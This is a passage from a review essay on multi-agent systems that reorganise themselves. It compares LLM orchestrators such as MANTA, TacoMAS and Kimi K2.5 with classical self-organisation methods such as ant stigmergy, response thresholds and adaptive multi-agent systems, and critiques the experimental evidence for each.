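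Finally, a controller either accepts the answer or permits one revision of the team, followed by one more turn. The planner may propose at most three edits. For example, if two parallel agents have tried to make the same change, MANTA usually rearranges them into a chain so that only one makes it. This division of work resembles the monitor, designers and manager of MOISE+, except that in MANTA a language model does the diagnosis and design.

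For tasks that require a lot of searching, MANTA makes a simpler repair that follows a fixed rule. It keeps the agent that made the most searches, dismisses the others, and gives the remaining agent all the evidence and an instruction to fill the gaps. This was the most common edit in the experiments, accounting for 68 of the 162, while only 15 edits added an agent.

Huang and colleagues compared MANTA with single agents, fixed teams and four systems that search for a good workflow in advance. They tested 30 questions from each of five benchmarks three times, with the model Gemma 4 in every role. MANTA averaged 74.0 per cent, against 68.2 for ADAS, the best of the others, and 59.3 for a single agent. MANTA scored higher than ADAS on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research (76.7 against 48.9), but lower on the office tasks of WorkBench (43.3 against 66.7).

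Huang and colleagues then removed one component at a time and tested the system on four of the benchmarks, excluding mathematics. Full MANTA scored 71.7 per cent. It scored 57.5 per cent when a fixed coordinator-and-workers team replaced the planner's choice, with repairs still allowed. It scored 60.8 per cent with the planner but no repairs, and 66.7 per cent without the playbook. They conclude that initial planning contributes most.

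Their main experiment suggests a different reading. It includes a fixed team with a coordinator, workers and no repairs, whose scores on the same four benchmarks average 58.3. Together, the figures form a rough two-by-two comparison:

| | No repair during the task | Repair allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinator and workers | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Team planned for the task | 60.8 | 71.7 |

Planning and repair each achieved little alone, but together they gained about 13 points. The comparison is only approximate, because the top left figure comes from a separate experiment, in which full MANTA averaged 69.7 on these benchmarks instead of 71.7. Differences of two or three points therefore mean very little. Still, repair seems to work best on a team that already roughly fits the task, and the figures don't support crediting most of the gain to planning.

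The auditor recommended a repair in 83 of 90 BrowseComp runs but in only one of 90 runs on PlanCraft, a set of crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft. MANTA's lead on PlanCraft (76.7 against 74.4 for the best fixed team) must therefore come almost entirely from the initial plan.

In the comparison with other systems, MANTA used 77,652 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per run. That is 3.6 times as many as a single agent used, but slightly fewer than any other multi-agent system. The next lowest was a simple vote, with 80,781. In the removal tests, full MANTA used 100,315 tokens, which includes the upkeep of the playbook and is more than voting used.

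### TacoMAS: fast changes to agents, slow changes to links

MANTA revises a team at most once. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows repeated revisions during a single query and also changes what the agents can do. An agent's capability includes its prompt, memory and tools, although in the experiments the system improves existing agents mainly by adding to their memory. The links between agents change more slowly than their capabilities, because an agent that has just adapted to its neighbours might otherwise lose them.

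The team starts with a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector, and then repeats these steps:

1. Every agent does its part of the work.
2. A judge model scores each agent's contribution between 0 and 1 and gives a reason.
3. A controlling language model diagnoses each agent's errors and writes a plan for the next round into its memory.
4. After every second round, if the team's answer still scores below a threshold, the controller edits the team. It may replace up to two agents and change up to four links.

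The run ends when the answer reaches the threshold, when ten rounds have passed, or when the controller stops it.

One task in the finance benchmark was to find out whether the software company Workday reports a gross or a net retention metric. The first team kept citing secondary sources. The controller replaced the calculator agent with a researcher, then made the search roles increasingly specialised, until an agent assigned to search only official company filings found the answer.

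Xu and colleagues compared TacoMAS with 20 baselines on four benchmarks. It was more accurate than the best baseline on every benchmark, by 13.3 points on average. On finance, its accuracy was 76.7 per cent, compared with 50.0 for a fixed team with the same five starting roles. The corresponding scores were 74.5 and 27.0 on a version of BrowseComp, 88.7 and 56.0 on PlanCraft, and 82.4 and 38.6 on WorkBench.

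Most of the gain on PlanCraft and WorkBench must come from something other than reorganisation, such as the controller's advice or the rule for stopping. The paper reports that the median PlanCraft run had no topology updates. Since the first update can come only after the second round, at least half of these runs must have finished within two rounds with the original team intact. The same is true of five of the seven types of WorkBench task.

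Topology probably matters more on the finance benchmark, where the hard questions had a median of ten updates. The paper is inconsistent here, because its stated settings allow only five. Xu and colleagues tested most directly whether changing the links helps by varying the update schedule on this benchmark. Accuracy was lower when they froze the topology or let it change too often.

The stopping rule may also make TacoMAS's comparison with a fixed team unfair. A judge's score determines when a run ends, and one of the judge prompts in the appendix checks an answer against the benchmark's grading rubric. The paper does not say clearly whether TacoMAS uses this prompt during a run. If it does, the system can find out that its answer is wrong and try again. MANTA avoids this problem because its planner and auditor never receive the benchmark's verdict.

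Xu and colleagues also prove that the team moves towards a locally good configuration, but they assume that each edit is more likely to help than to harm, which is much of what the theorem should establish. Even under that assumption, if an edit helps with probability p, the bound allows a remaining error as large as the limit on edits divided by 2p − 1. With p = 0.6 and a limit of six edits, that is 6/0.2 = 30 edits, but a team of five has only 25 agents and possible links to change. The proof therefore guarantees little about a small team unless the controller is much more reliable than the proof assumes.

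### Orchestrators that learn from experience

The planner in MANTA and the controller in TacoMAS are general language models that follow a prompt. Other researchers train the component in charge by reinforcement learning, so that it learns from the results of many tasks. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (November 2026), an orchestrator can either call one of M workers, at a cost c<sub>j</sub> for worker j, or stop. It can make at most K calls, and at the end it receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the result.

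An earlier example is the "puppeteer" that Dang, Qian and colleagues describe in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025). It has a fixed pool of agents with different models, tools and styles of reasoning, and after each step it chooses who acts next. Nobody draws a topology in advance, but the sequence of choices produces one. The reward combines the quality of the answer, r, with the cost of each step:

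At the last step, R<sub>T</sub> = r − λC<sub>T</sub>, and at each earlier step, R<sub>t</sub> = γR<sub>t+1</sub> − λC<sub>t</sub>, where C<sub>t</sub> = F · log(1 + t/φ).

F reflects the computation used, φ is the maximum number of steps, γ discounts later rewards and λ sets the weight of cost against quality. Because C<sub>t</sub> grows with t, later steps reduce the reward more, which encourages the orchestrator to finish early.

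With a pool of large models, training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773, while the number of tokens fell. The orchestrator came to rely on fewer agents and called them repeatedly in loops. With a pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the score fell on two of the four benchmarks. These gains come from learning across tasks. Dang and colleagues did not test an orchestrator that fixes the whole sequence before a task begins, so their results don't show how much it helps to react during the task.

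The best-documented trained swarm from a commercial laboratory comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) creates its own subagents, with roles to suit the task, and runs them in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents frozen, because a wrong final answer does not reveal which agent was at fault. The reward is

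r = λ₁ r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂ r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tends to do everything itself. The middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete, because otherwise the orchestrator could collect reward by creating many subagents for no purpose. The last term measures success at the task. During training, the weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero, so that by the end only success at the task is rewarded.

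Moonshot limits the orchestrator by "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus the longest subagent branch in each parallel stage. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the agents take 53 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two halves of 15 steps, the count drops to 16, but the total is still 53.

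On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4 per cent and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6. However, the single agent reached 74.9 when it discarded its history each time its context window filled up, so one agent could achieve most of the 17.8-point gain without a team. The swarm's speed advantage is clearer. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, it reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent.

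Kimi's announcement of K2.5 gives a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. K2.6 raises this to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to the May 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. The review treats the K2.6 figures as evidence of the scale of deployment, but not as a training result that others could reproduce. K2.5 was the only industrial system in the review's sample whose makers had publicly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

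Academic groups have since worked on identifying which decision deserves the credit. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains an orchestrator to write one specification of the agents' duties, capacity levels and dependencies, and warns that the final reward alone does not show which of these choices helped. *E³-Orch* (2026) lets its orchestrator revise the plan as results come in. During training, it tries alternatives at the orchestrator's decision points and compares what follows from each.

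### Extra computation and stronger planners

A team that reorganises often gets more time, more attempts or advice from a better model, and any of these could raise its score without a change of structure. For DyLAN and the puppeteer, extra computation during the task is an unlikely explanation, because both improved while using less of it. (Their figures leave out most of the cost of preparation, though: DyLAN's preliminary trial and the puppeteer's training.)

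In MANTA, allowing repairs raised token use from 72,105 to 100,315 per run, or 39 per cent. It also gave the agents a second turn, which might have helped even with the old structure. Huang and colleagues suggest the right control as future work, which is to replay the run from the same point with an equal budget but without the edit to the structure. Their test of larger repair budgets can't replace this control, because they counted a task as solved if MANTA had solved it at that budget or a smaller one. The score therefore could not fall as the budget grew, which would also be true of plain retries.

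Still, token use alone does not explain MANTA's results. A group-chat debate used 201,651 tokens per run and averaged 65.5 per cent, compared with MANTA's 74.0. Replacing the planner with a fixed team increased token use and lowered the score. The comparison for Kimi K2.5 is harder to judge, because a budget counted in critical steps allows a swarm to do far more total work than a single agent.

A stronger planner cannot explain MANTA's lead either, since Gemma 4 did all the planning, auditing and solving. A stronger controller could well explain the gains in TacoMAS, where the agents ran on a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro advised them after every round. Xu and colleagues found improvements with other controllers too, but they compared accuracy before and after the whole process, which includes the advice. The frozen-topology test on finance helps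 separate the effect of reorganising from that of the advice, since the frozen team presumably still received advice. But none of the 20 baselines is Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone, so one can't tell whether the team was worth having. Xu and colleagues also report cost as the number of model calls, which counts a call to the large model the same as a call to the small one.

One experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026) separates advice from organisation more cleanly. The orchestrator could choose only which earlier solution a subagent should continue from, and could not write instructions. The researchers gave this job to Claude Sonnet 4.6 because MiniMax-M2.5, the model behind the subagents, struggled even with this narrow choice. A capable model therefore seems to help direct effort as well as supply ideas. In a separate comparison at 50 dollars per task, the full system beat CORAL, another multi-agent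 system, on 10 of 15 open-ended problems and matched it on two. Because both systems spent the same amount, extra computation is a less likely explanation for the result, but they differ in more than their organisation.

### Who holds the power to reorganise

None of these systems is self-organising in the strong sense, which rules out central control from inside as well as outside the system. In MANTA, whose paper uses the term "self-evolving" in its title, only the orchestration layer decides which agents join and which ones talk to each other, and it does not work on the task itself. TacoMAS's controller makes the same decisions, within limits on the number of edits.

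The word "swarm" can mislead for the same reason. In robotics it usually suggests many simple agents without a leader, whereas *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy in which a single orchestrator creates and coordinates the subagents and assembles the final result. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players, and explains that only the orchestrator is trained. K2.5's orchestrator can also use tools itself, so one could count it as a member of the team and call the swarm weakly self-organising, like the termite nest with its queen. DyLAN gives the agents a little more control, because their ratings of each other determine which of them remain after the trial. But an algorithm adds up the ratings, and a separate model removes agents during the task.

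Central control makes these systems fairly simple to build, but the controller can use only the information that fits in its input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single controller may become a bottleneck on long tasks and miss local coordination failures, and they suggest using several controllers under a higher-level one. In the present design, a searcher that notices another agent repeating its work can report this in its output, but it has to wait for the controller to act.

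## The case for self-organisation by local rules

A controller can deal with a problem only after learning of it and finding a suitable response. Supporters of self-organisation argue that controllers of large or open systems often cannot do both. *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) states that some applications are too big for central or hierarchical control, and that others run in surroundings so unpredictable that supervision is difficult. On this view, the agents nearest to a disturbance should adjust to it themselves, using what they can perceive locally.

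*Decentralized Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organizations* (Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, 2012) gives the example of a university network in which a computer in a graphics lab regularly fetches maps from a computer in a geography lab. When the geography computer is switched off, the graphics computer sends its requests to a neighbouring computer, which forwards them to a second geography computer and passes the maps back. Maps are large files, so this detour wastes memory and bandwidth, and it would be better for the graphics computer and the second geography computer to connect directly. They can detect this from their own traffic, but an administrator might miss it because different people run the machines and nobody can predict their loads.

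Kota and colleagues also object to earlier methods of explicit reorganisation. The diagnostic system of Horling, Benyo and Lesser matches faults to repairs prepared in advance, which does not work if the designer cannot anticipate every state of the system. This objection is weaker against language-model controllers, which can propose their own repairs.

The argument so far is only about the limits of central control. Whether local rules do better depends on what the rules are.

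### Three mandatory properties

AgentLink, a European network of agent researchers, set up a forum group that spent eighteen months defining and comparing self-organising systems. In their report on its work, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues treat three properties as mandatory for a self-organising multi-agent system. Two of them, decentralised control and the absence of explicit external control, define the strong kind of self-organisation described earlier. The third is dynamic operation, which means the organisation keeps evolving as the system runs.

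The ten delivery robots would not be externally independent if an operator ordered them to the freight yard, and their control would not be decentralised if one robot assigned the others their districts. They would not meet the requirement of dynamic operation if they negotiated a division of labour each morning and then kept it fixed for the day.

The group also lists twelve characteristics that often accompany self-organisation but do not establish it, such as simple local rules, redundancy and multiple stable states. For example, a thermostat follows a simple local rule but has no organisation to change.

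### Stigmergy: marks in the environment

In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites coordinate their building without direct contact. One termite changes the nest, and the changed nest influences what the next termite does. He called this stigmergy. Foraging ants coordinate similarly through pheromone, a chemical they leave on the ground when they find food. Other ants tend to follow the trail and strengthen it, while unused trails fade as the pheromone evaporates.

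Ant algorithms turn this into a method for finding good routes. Gleizes and Picard, in *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the usual formulas. An ant at point i moves to point j with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = τ<sub>ij</sub><sup>α</sup> η<sub>ij</sub><sup>β</sup> / Σ<sub>l</sub> τ<sub>il</sub><sup>α</sup> η<sub>il</sub><sup>β</sup>

where τ is the amount of pheromone on a link, η is 1 divided by the link's length, and α and β set how much each of these matters. The sum covers all the moves open to the ant. After a trip of length L, the ant adds Q/L to every link it used, where Q is a constant, so shorter trips leave stronger marks. Meanwhile a share ρ of the old pheromone evaporates:

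τ(t + 1) = (1 − ρ) τ(t) + new deposits.

Suppose the ten delivery robots leave electronic marks and can cross the river by a 1-kilometre bridge route or a 2-kilometre ford route. Let α = 1, β = 0, Q = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and let both routes start with a mark of 1. In the first round, about five robots take each route. The bridge's mark becomes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 and the ford's becomes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, so the next robot chooses the bridge with probability 5.5/8.5, or 65 per cent. After another round the probability rises to 74 per cent, although no robot has compared the two distances.

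If the bridge then closes, robots that try it leave no new marks, and the old mark halves each round. On average, 61 per cent of the robots still head for the bridge after one round, 40 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. Without evaporation (ρ = 0 from the start), more than half would still head for the closed bridge after three rounds. The group can thus settle on a good route through reinforcement and abandon it through evaporation if it stops working.

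Agents can also leave marks other than trails, such as bookings. In the AgentLink group's factory example, orders must find a route through workstations that sometimes break down. Each order sends out software "ants" to query the machines' expected availability, then books its intended route. The bookings help the machines forecast their own loads, so later ants collect better information and the orders can plan better. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues expect this loop to improve the forecasts until noise and disturbances set a limit. No agent has a view of the whole factory, and a change to one workstation affects only the agent that manages it.

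### Response thresholds: who takes up a task

Agents can also divide work without leaving marks for each other if unfinished work is noticeable, as a growing pile of parcels is. Suppose that every agent has a threshold θ for a task and that s measures how strongly the task calls for attention. In the fixed-threshold model that three biologists, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, published in 1996, the agent takes up the task with probability

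T = s² / (s² + θ²).

An agent whose threshold equals the stimulus responds half the time. At a stimulus of 5, an agent with a threshold of 1 responds with probability 25/26, or 0.96, and an agent with a threshold of 10 responds with probability 25/125, or 0.20. The low-threshold agent therefore does most of the work and keeps the stimulus low. If it fails, work accumulates and the stimulus rises. Once the stimulus reaches 20, the high-threshold agent responds with probability 400/500, or 0.80.

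Nobody has to detect the failure or appoint a successor. But the second worker cannot tell a failed colleague from a rush of new work. This does no harm if both call for another worker, but it could if the task itself destroyed the first one.

The same biologists showed that fixed thresholds can account for ant behaviour that Wilson had observed in experiments in 1984 (Bonabeau, Deneubourg and Theraulaz (1998)). But a model with fixed thresholds assumes that the workers already differ. To explain how identical workers come to specialise, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let the thresholds change with experience. A worker's threshold for a task falls at rate ξ while it performs the task and rises at rate φ while it does not. If it spends a fraction x of its time on the task, the threshold falls overall when

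x > φ / (ξ + φ).

With the paper's values of ξ = 10 and φ = 1, any worker that spends more than one eleventh of its time on a task becomes more responsive to it, and so is likely to do even more of it.

In one simulation, five workers started with the same threshold of 500 for each of two tasks. Three came to specialise in one task, spending about 55 per cent of their time on it and 5 per cent on the other. The remaining two specialised in the other task, spending about 80 per cent of their time on it and 5 per cent on the first. The smaller group made up for its size by working more, so each task received the equivalent of 1.75 full-time workers (3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.05 and 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.05). This equal split was right because demand for the two tasks grew equally fast.

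A similar principle works in robots. In *Division of Labour in a Group of Robots*, Labella, Dorigo and Deneubourg gave object-retrieving robots a controller inspired by ant foraging. Each robot adapts a parameter using only local information. The group became more efficient and divided the labour, and the robots best at retrieving were more likely to become active retrievers.

### Cooperative agents that repair their own situations

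Ant trails and thresholds copy particular natural mechanisms. Researchers in Toulouse developed the theory of adaptive multi-agent systems (AMAS) as a general method for building agents that reorganise themselves. It is based on the idea that changing how the parts of a system connect changes what the system does. Gleizes and Picard illustrate this with five agents: a multiplier, an adder and the numbers 2, 10 and 100. If 2 and 10 go to the multiplier and 100 to the adder, the result is 2 × 10 + 100 = 120. If 10 and 100 swap places, the same agents produce 2 × 100 + 10 = 210.

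The agents don't know what result the whole system should produce, so they need some other reason to change places. In AMAS the reason is a failure of cooperation. An agent is in a cooperative situation if it meets three conditions:

1. It understands all the signals it perceives, without ambiguity.
2. The information it receives is useful for its reasoning.
3. Its reasoning leads to actions that are useful to others.

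Any violation is a "non-cooperative situation". For example, an agent may receive a message it cannot interpret, learn nothing from a message it understands, or want a resource that another agent is about to use. The designer lists the situations each type of agent might meet and writes a response to each, much as a programmer writes code to handle exceptions. An agent does its normal job until it detects one of these situations, and then acts to get out of it. It also tries to avoid those it can foresee.

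The AgentLink group applied this approach to its factory example too. The factory has ten workstations with different capabilities, operators with different qualifications, and containers that typically hold about ten parts. In the AMAS design, the containers and operators are agents and the workstations are resources. Each container looks for a workstation that can process its parts and a qualified operator to work there, while operators look for containers they can serve. The agents start with no knowledge of each other and remember a limited number of those they meet. They can negotiate directly at a workstation or leave a booking there for others to find.

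If an operator falls ill, the container waiting for her can no longer meet its constraints, so it looks for another partner. This may disrupt another booking and trigger another search. The process stops when every agent has a partner and has relaxed its constraints as little as possible. The design covers only part of the original problem because it leaves out the automated transporter and some global constraints.

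In their slides, Gleizes and Picard describe a simulation in which robots carry boxes between two rooms through corridors too narrow for two robots to pass. When two meet head-on, a robot moves aside if it can, and otherwise the one closer to its goal has priority. These rules weren't enough, because the robots kept repeating their mistakes. The researchers therefore let each robot remember where it had met oncoming traffic and steer away from those places. The robots came to use each corridor for one direction, even though they had no concept of a corridor and did not communicate. Picard and Gleizes say in *Cooperative Self-Organization to Design Robust and Adaptive Collectives* that the aim was to show that cooperation can make a group of agents both adaptive and robust. The slides also list two drawbacks: the robots have to know their absolute position, and the parameters are hard to set.

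### What the adequacy theorem establishes

A list of local repairs does not guarantee that the whole system will do anything useful. For that guarantee, the AMAS researchers rely on what they call the functional-adequacy theorem. A system is functionally adequate if it does what its environment, including its users, expects of it. In Gleizes and Picard's version, for any functionally adequate system in a given environment, there is a system that performs an equivalent function and has a cooperative internal medium (roughly, its agents cooperate with each other). The theorem assumes that the system consists of interacting agents that each perform part of the overall function, and that every interaction is cooperative, conflicting or indifferent.

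If the theorem is true, designers lose nothing by considering only cooperative systems, because for every adequate system there is a cooperative one that does the same thing. But the theorem does not guarantee that the cooperative system they have built is adequate. That requires a stronger claim, which Camps, Gleizes and Trouilhet put forward as a thesis in *Properties Analysis of a Learning Method for Adaptive Systems*: "Any system having a cooperative internal medium is functionally adequate". IRIT, the Toulouse laboratory where the theory originated, writes that its researchers have shown the collective function to be adequate when every agent acts cooperatively. Gleizes and Picard's slides state the theorem and its assumptions but do not prove it.

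The stronger claim is plausible only if every failure of the whole system shows up as a non-cooperative situation that some agent can detect, which isn't obviously true. For example, the ten delivery robots could hand over parcels smoothly and never block each other, yet always deliver urgent medicine late because each robot takes the nearest parcel first. No robot would be in a conflict or receive a useless message. Supporters could reply that the system must also cooperate with its environment, so a complaint from the hospital would count as a signal that something is wrong. This reply works only if the complaint reaches a robot that can respond to it.

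The practical difficulty is making the list of situations complete. In their overview, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is always possible in theory because the designer can list the situations related to an agent's skills. The list could still be very long. Georgé, Edmonds and Glize (2004), in *Making Self-Organising Adaptive Multiagent Systems Work*, accept that the designer's effort should go into identifying these situations, and describe a flood-forecasting system that uses the approach.

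### Agents that change their own working relations

In Kota and colleagues' method, agents keep an explicit record of whom they work with and revise it in pairs. Two agents can be acquaintances, peers who occasionally pass each other work, or superior and subordinate. An agent that has to assign a piece of work does it itself if it has the skill and the capacity. Otherwise it tries its subordinates, and it turns to its peers only if neither it nor its subordinates have the skill. If this fails too, it passes the work back to a superior. Each extra relation gives an agent another place to send work but takes time to consider.

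A pair of agents decides whether to change its relation by estimating how the change would have affected the organisation in the past. The value of a change is

V = Δload<sub>x</sub> + Δload<sub>y</sub> + Δload<sub>others</sub> + Δcost<sub>messages</sub> + Δcost<sub>reorganising</sub>

where savings count as positive and extra burdens as negative. The agents choose the option with the highest value, and leaving things as they are has a value of 0. If agent x is considering y as a new subordinate, the estimated burden on x is

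Δload<sub>x</sub> = −M · A · f.

Here M is the effort needed to consider one relation, A is the number of pieces of work x has assigned so far, and f is the fraction of time that x was full and had work waiting.

Suppose M = 0.5 and x has assigned 200 pieces of work and was full 40 per cent of the time. The burden on x is then −0.5 × 200 × 0.4 = −40. Suppose also that the link would have put a burden of 5 on y, spared intermediaries 55 and saved 10 in messages, and that making the change subtracts 1. The total is −40 − 5 + 55 + 10 − 1 = 19, so the agents form the link. If x had been full 80 per cent of the time, the total would be −21 and they would not form it. Both agents work for the organisation and accept the result even if it increases their own load.

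Deciding whether to reorganise also takes effort, so at each step an agent reconsiders only some of its relations, chosen at random. It reconsiders more when it has spare capacity or when many of its recent reviews led to changes. Two additions help when circumstances change. An overloaded agent looks for a new subordinate that offers the service it most needs and can't get from its present ones, which brings newcomers into the organisation. Agents also give recent interactions more weight than old ones. The researchers had tried Q-learning, which the soccer team's selector used, but it needed a separate learner for every pair of agents and did not learn useful values.

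They tested the method on simulated organisations that started with up to 25 agents, running 1,000 simulations for each result. Organisations whose agents gained or lost abilities faced 3,000 tasks over 4,000 time steps. Profit was the reward for completed tasks, which fell with delay, minus the cost of messages and changed relations. The upper limit was a central directory that showed every agent, instantly and at no cost, which capable agent had the most spare capacity. One comparison method changed relations at random, at about the same rate as their own. Another, by Glinton, Sycara and Scerri, has an agent seeking a new link send a token wandering through the network. The table gives each method's profit as a percentage of the central directory's, using the better of two versions of the token method.

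| Agents' abilities | Tasks | Kota and colleagues | Random changes | Token method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually increase | Dissimilar | 93.5 | 76.2 | 58.6 |
| Gradually decrease | Dissimilar | 88.2 | 72.4 | 50.2 |
| Gradually increase | Similar | 74.7 | 55.7 | 40.4 |
| Gradually decrease | Similar | 78.8 | 47.1 | 31.8 |

The lead over random change is more informative than the lead over the token method. Glinton and colleagues designed the token method for networks with one kind of link, where links take up none of an agent's capacity, so its poor scores here are weak evidence of how well it works in that setting. In organisations with fixed membership and abilities, the lead over the other decentralised methods shrank from a peak of 40 per cent of profit to 10 per cent as the agents became more alike, since it hardly matters who works with whom if every agent can do every job.

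The experiments leave out two comparisons that would help to decide between local and explicit reorganisation. The first is with a well-designed organisation that stays fixed, which would show how much the agents gain by adapting. The second is with a realistic central reorganiser that uses resources to gather its information. The central directory in the experiments uses none, and the researchers themselves call it impractical, so the remaining gap of 6 to 25 per cent in the table doesn't measure what a real system would lose by doing without a manager.

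Later work has refined how agents choose which relations to review. *Efficient Self Adapting Agent Organizations* (2013), for example, proposes four ways to choose, one each based on a fixed rule, need, performance and satisfaction.

### The AgentLink comparison of mechanisms

The AgentLink group tried to give engineers a basis for choosing a self-organisation mechanism. It used the three mandatory properties and the twelve optional ones to compare four designs for managing a computer network, two for factories and one for finding the shape of a molecule.

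For the computer network, stigmergy did best, showing every characteristic except hierarchy. A design based on holons (units that are both wholes and parts of larger units) showed most of them, although the researchers had yet to test several. A peer-to-peer design clearly showed three and others in a weaker sense. In the remaining design, each computer remembers which neighbours handled delegated tasks well and routes new tasks accordingly. This design clearly showed only simple local rules and the absence of external control. In the factory, stigmergy and AMAS had similar results.

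Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues tentatively conclude from the network results that mechanisms that draw more on nature show more of the expected characteristics. This is nearly circular, because many of those characteristics come from the study of natural systems. The count is also a poor measure of quality, because it includes instability, which few engineers would want, and gives it the same weight as adaptivity. Nobody had implemented the routing design, as Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues acknowledge, so its low count partly reflects a lack of evidence.

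The same paper suggests better measures, such as whether a system reorganises after a disturbance and how long it takes, but its comparison doesn't include them. In the molecule example, each atom is an agent that moves to reduce the worst energy in its neighbourhood. The paper reports that computing time grew linearly with the size of the problem, but not how close the resulting shapes came to the lowest possible energy. The comparison is useful as a catalogue of designs, but it does not show that any of them outperforms another.

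### Oscillation

If many agents respond to the same local signal, they may all respond at once. Suppose every idle delivery robot heads for the yard as soon as the pile of parcels there exceeds a fixed limit. The robots clear the pile but leave the northern streets unserved, then all rush back.

Response thresholds reduce this risk because each agent responds with some probability, and thresholds can differ between agents. If ten robots share a fixed limit of 5.5, the number that respond jumps from none to ten when the stimulus rises from 5 to 6. If they instead have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 in the formula for T, the expected number rises only from 5.1 to 5.8, so the group can match its effort to the demand more gradually.

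The method of Kota and colleagues has a different safeguard: it allows a change only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In one experiment they added temporary agents at time 500 and removed them at time 1500. The rate of reorganisation jumped when the new agents arrived and returned to its earlier level by about time 700. It settled even faster after they left. This is good evidence against large swings, although a steady average rate could still include a few pairs of agents that keep making and breaking the same relation.

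The safeguards depend on suitable parameters. In simulations by Theraulaz and colleagues, workers' learned thresholds fluctuated a lot when the forgetting rate φ was just under 0.4 (where ξ + φ = 11). So many workers were specialists that the stimulus stayed very low and individual workers rarely had a reason to act.

### Poor but stable arrangements

Local improvement can also stop at an arrangement that is stable but not good. In the river example, suppose the bridge has been closed for so long that all ten robots use the ford. They add 5 to the ford's mark each round while half of the old mark evaporates, so the mark settles at 10. The bridge's mark has practically disappeared, so when the bridge reopens, the robots will almost never try it unless they have some reason to explore.

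Suppose someone gives the reopened bridge a fresh mark of 1. With α = 1, the probability of choosing it is 1/11, or 9 per cent, and rises on average to 13 per cent after one round and 18 per cent after two. With α = 2, the probability starts at 1/101, or 1 per cent, and falls to 0.4 per cent after one round, so the robots will probably stay with the longer route. A higher α makes the group commit faster to the better of two routes, but also makes it harder to switch routes later.

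Agents that revise their relations in pairs face a similar problem. If an improvement requires two changes, each harmful on its own, neither pair has a reason to go first. A manager that can see both pairs could make the changes together.

In their overview, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues accept that stigmergy is more likely to produce suboptimal solutions, but argue that it is still fairly effective for its low development cost. They add that having many acceptable solutions makes a system robust, since it can fall back on another one. This argument is reasonable where any decent solution will do, and it resembles Corkill and Lesser's case for settling for a satisfactory organisation. It does not help if only one arrangement is acceptable, as in the overview's example of robot footballers that have to take up specific positions.

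### Slow convergence

Local information takes time to spread, and learned specialisation can be especially slow to adjust. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated a colony of 100 workers and removed the 50 that specialised in one of two tasks. The remaining workers began to take over that task only if the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time units. If the specialists were gone for more than about 3,700, the replacements tended to keep doing the task even after the specialists returned.

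One reply is that a group can respond immediately with its existing thresholds, without specialising first. In the worked example of the two workers, the reluctant one steps in as soon as enough work has piled up, even though its threshold has not changed. Learning affects how the group divides the work in the long run.

Speed also depends on how many options each agent has to review. The agents in Kota and colleagues' study pick relations at random, so one with 20 acquaintances needs about 80 picks on average to review them all. Reviewing everyone at every step would avoid this delay, but when the researchers tried it and raised the cost of each review, the organisation's profit eventually fell below zero. With random picks, profit declined only slightly, because adapting more slowly left the agents time to work.

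These replies show that convergence can be fast enough in particular simulations, but they do not set an upper limit on how long it will take. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues write that experiments on stigmergic systems can provide only statistical confidence that a system will reach the desired behaviour. A delivery service could use such experiments to estimate how long its robots usually take to reorganise after a depot closes, but not to guarantee that they will finish within an hour.

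## The case for emergence, and how to recognise it

People who write local rules usually know what they want the group to do, such as serve both banks of a river. The case for emergence is that a group can also produce something useful that nobody worked out in advance and that no agent represents. Nobody worked out in advance that the delivery robots would form convoys at the narrow bridge, and no robot represented the convoys, but they were not useful. Researchers sometimes call a result emergent merely because it surprised them, so making the case requires a definition that other people can check.

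### Emergence and self-organisation as separate properties

De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, reviewed how earlier writers had used both terms and proposed a definition of each. Their definition of emergence is the one given earlier, a new group-level pattern produced by interactions, but it also requires the pattern to arise over time. Their definition of self-organisation requires a system to acquire and maintain structure without external control, so it includes the weak kind, which has a controller inside the system.

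A self-organising system can take in data from outside, but not instructions. De Wolf and Holvoet give the example of plugging a device into a computer. The computer organises itself if it configures its own drivers, but not if the user has to install them. Whether a system counts as self-organising also depends on where one draws its boundary. If the human operator counts as part of the delivery service, even the operator's edit to the robots' shared file comes from inside the system.

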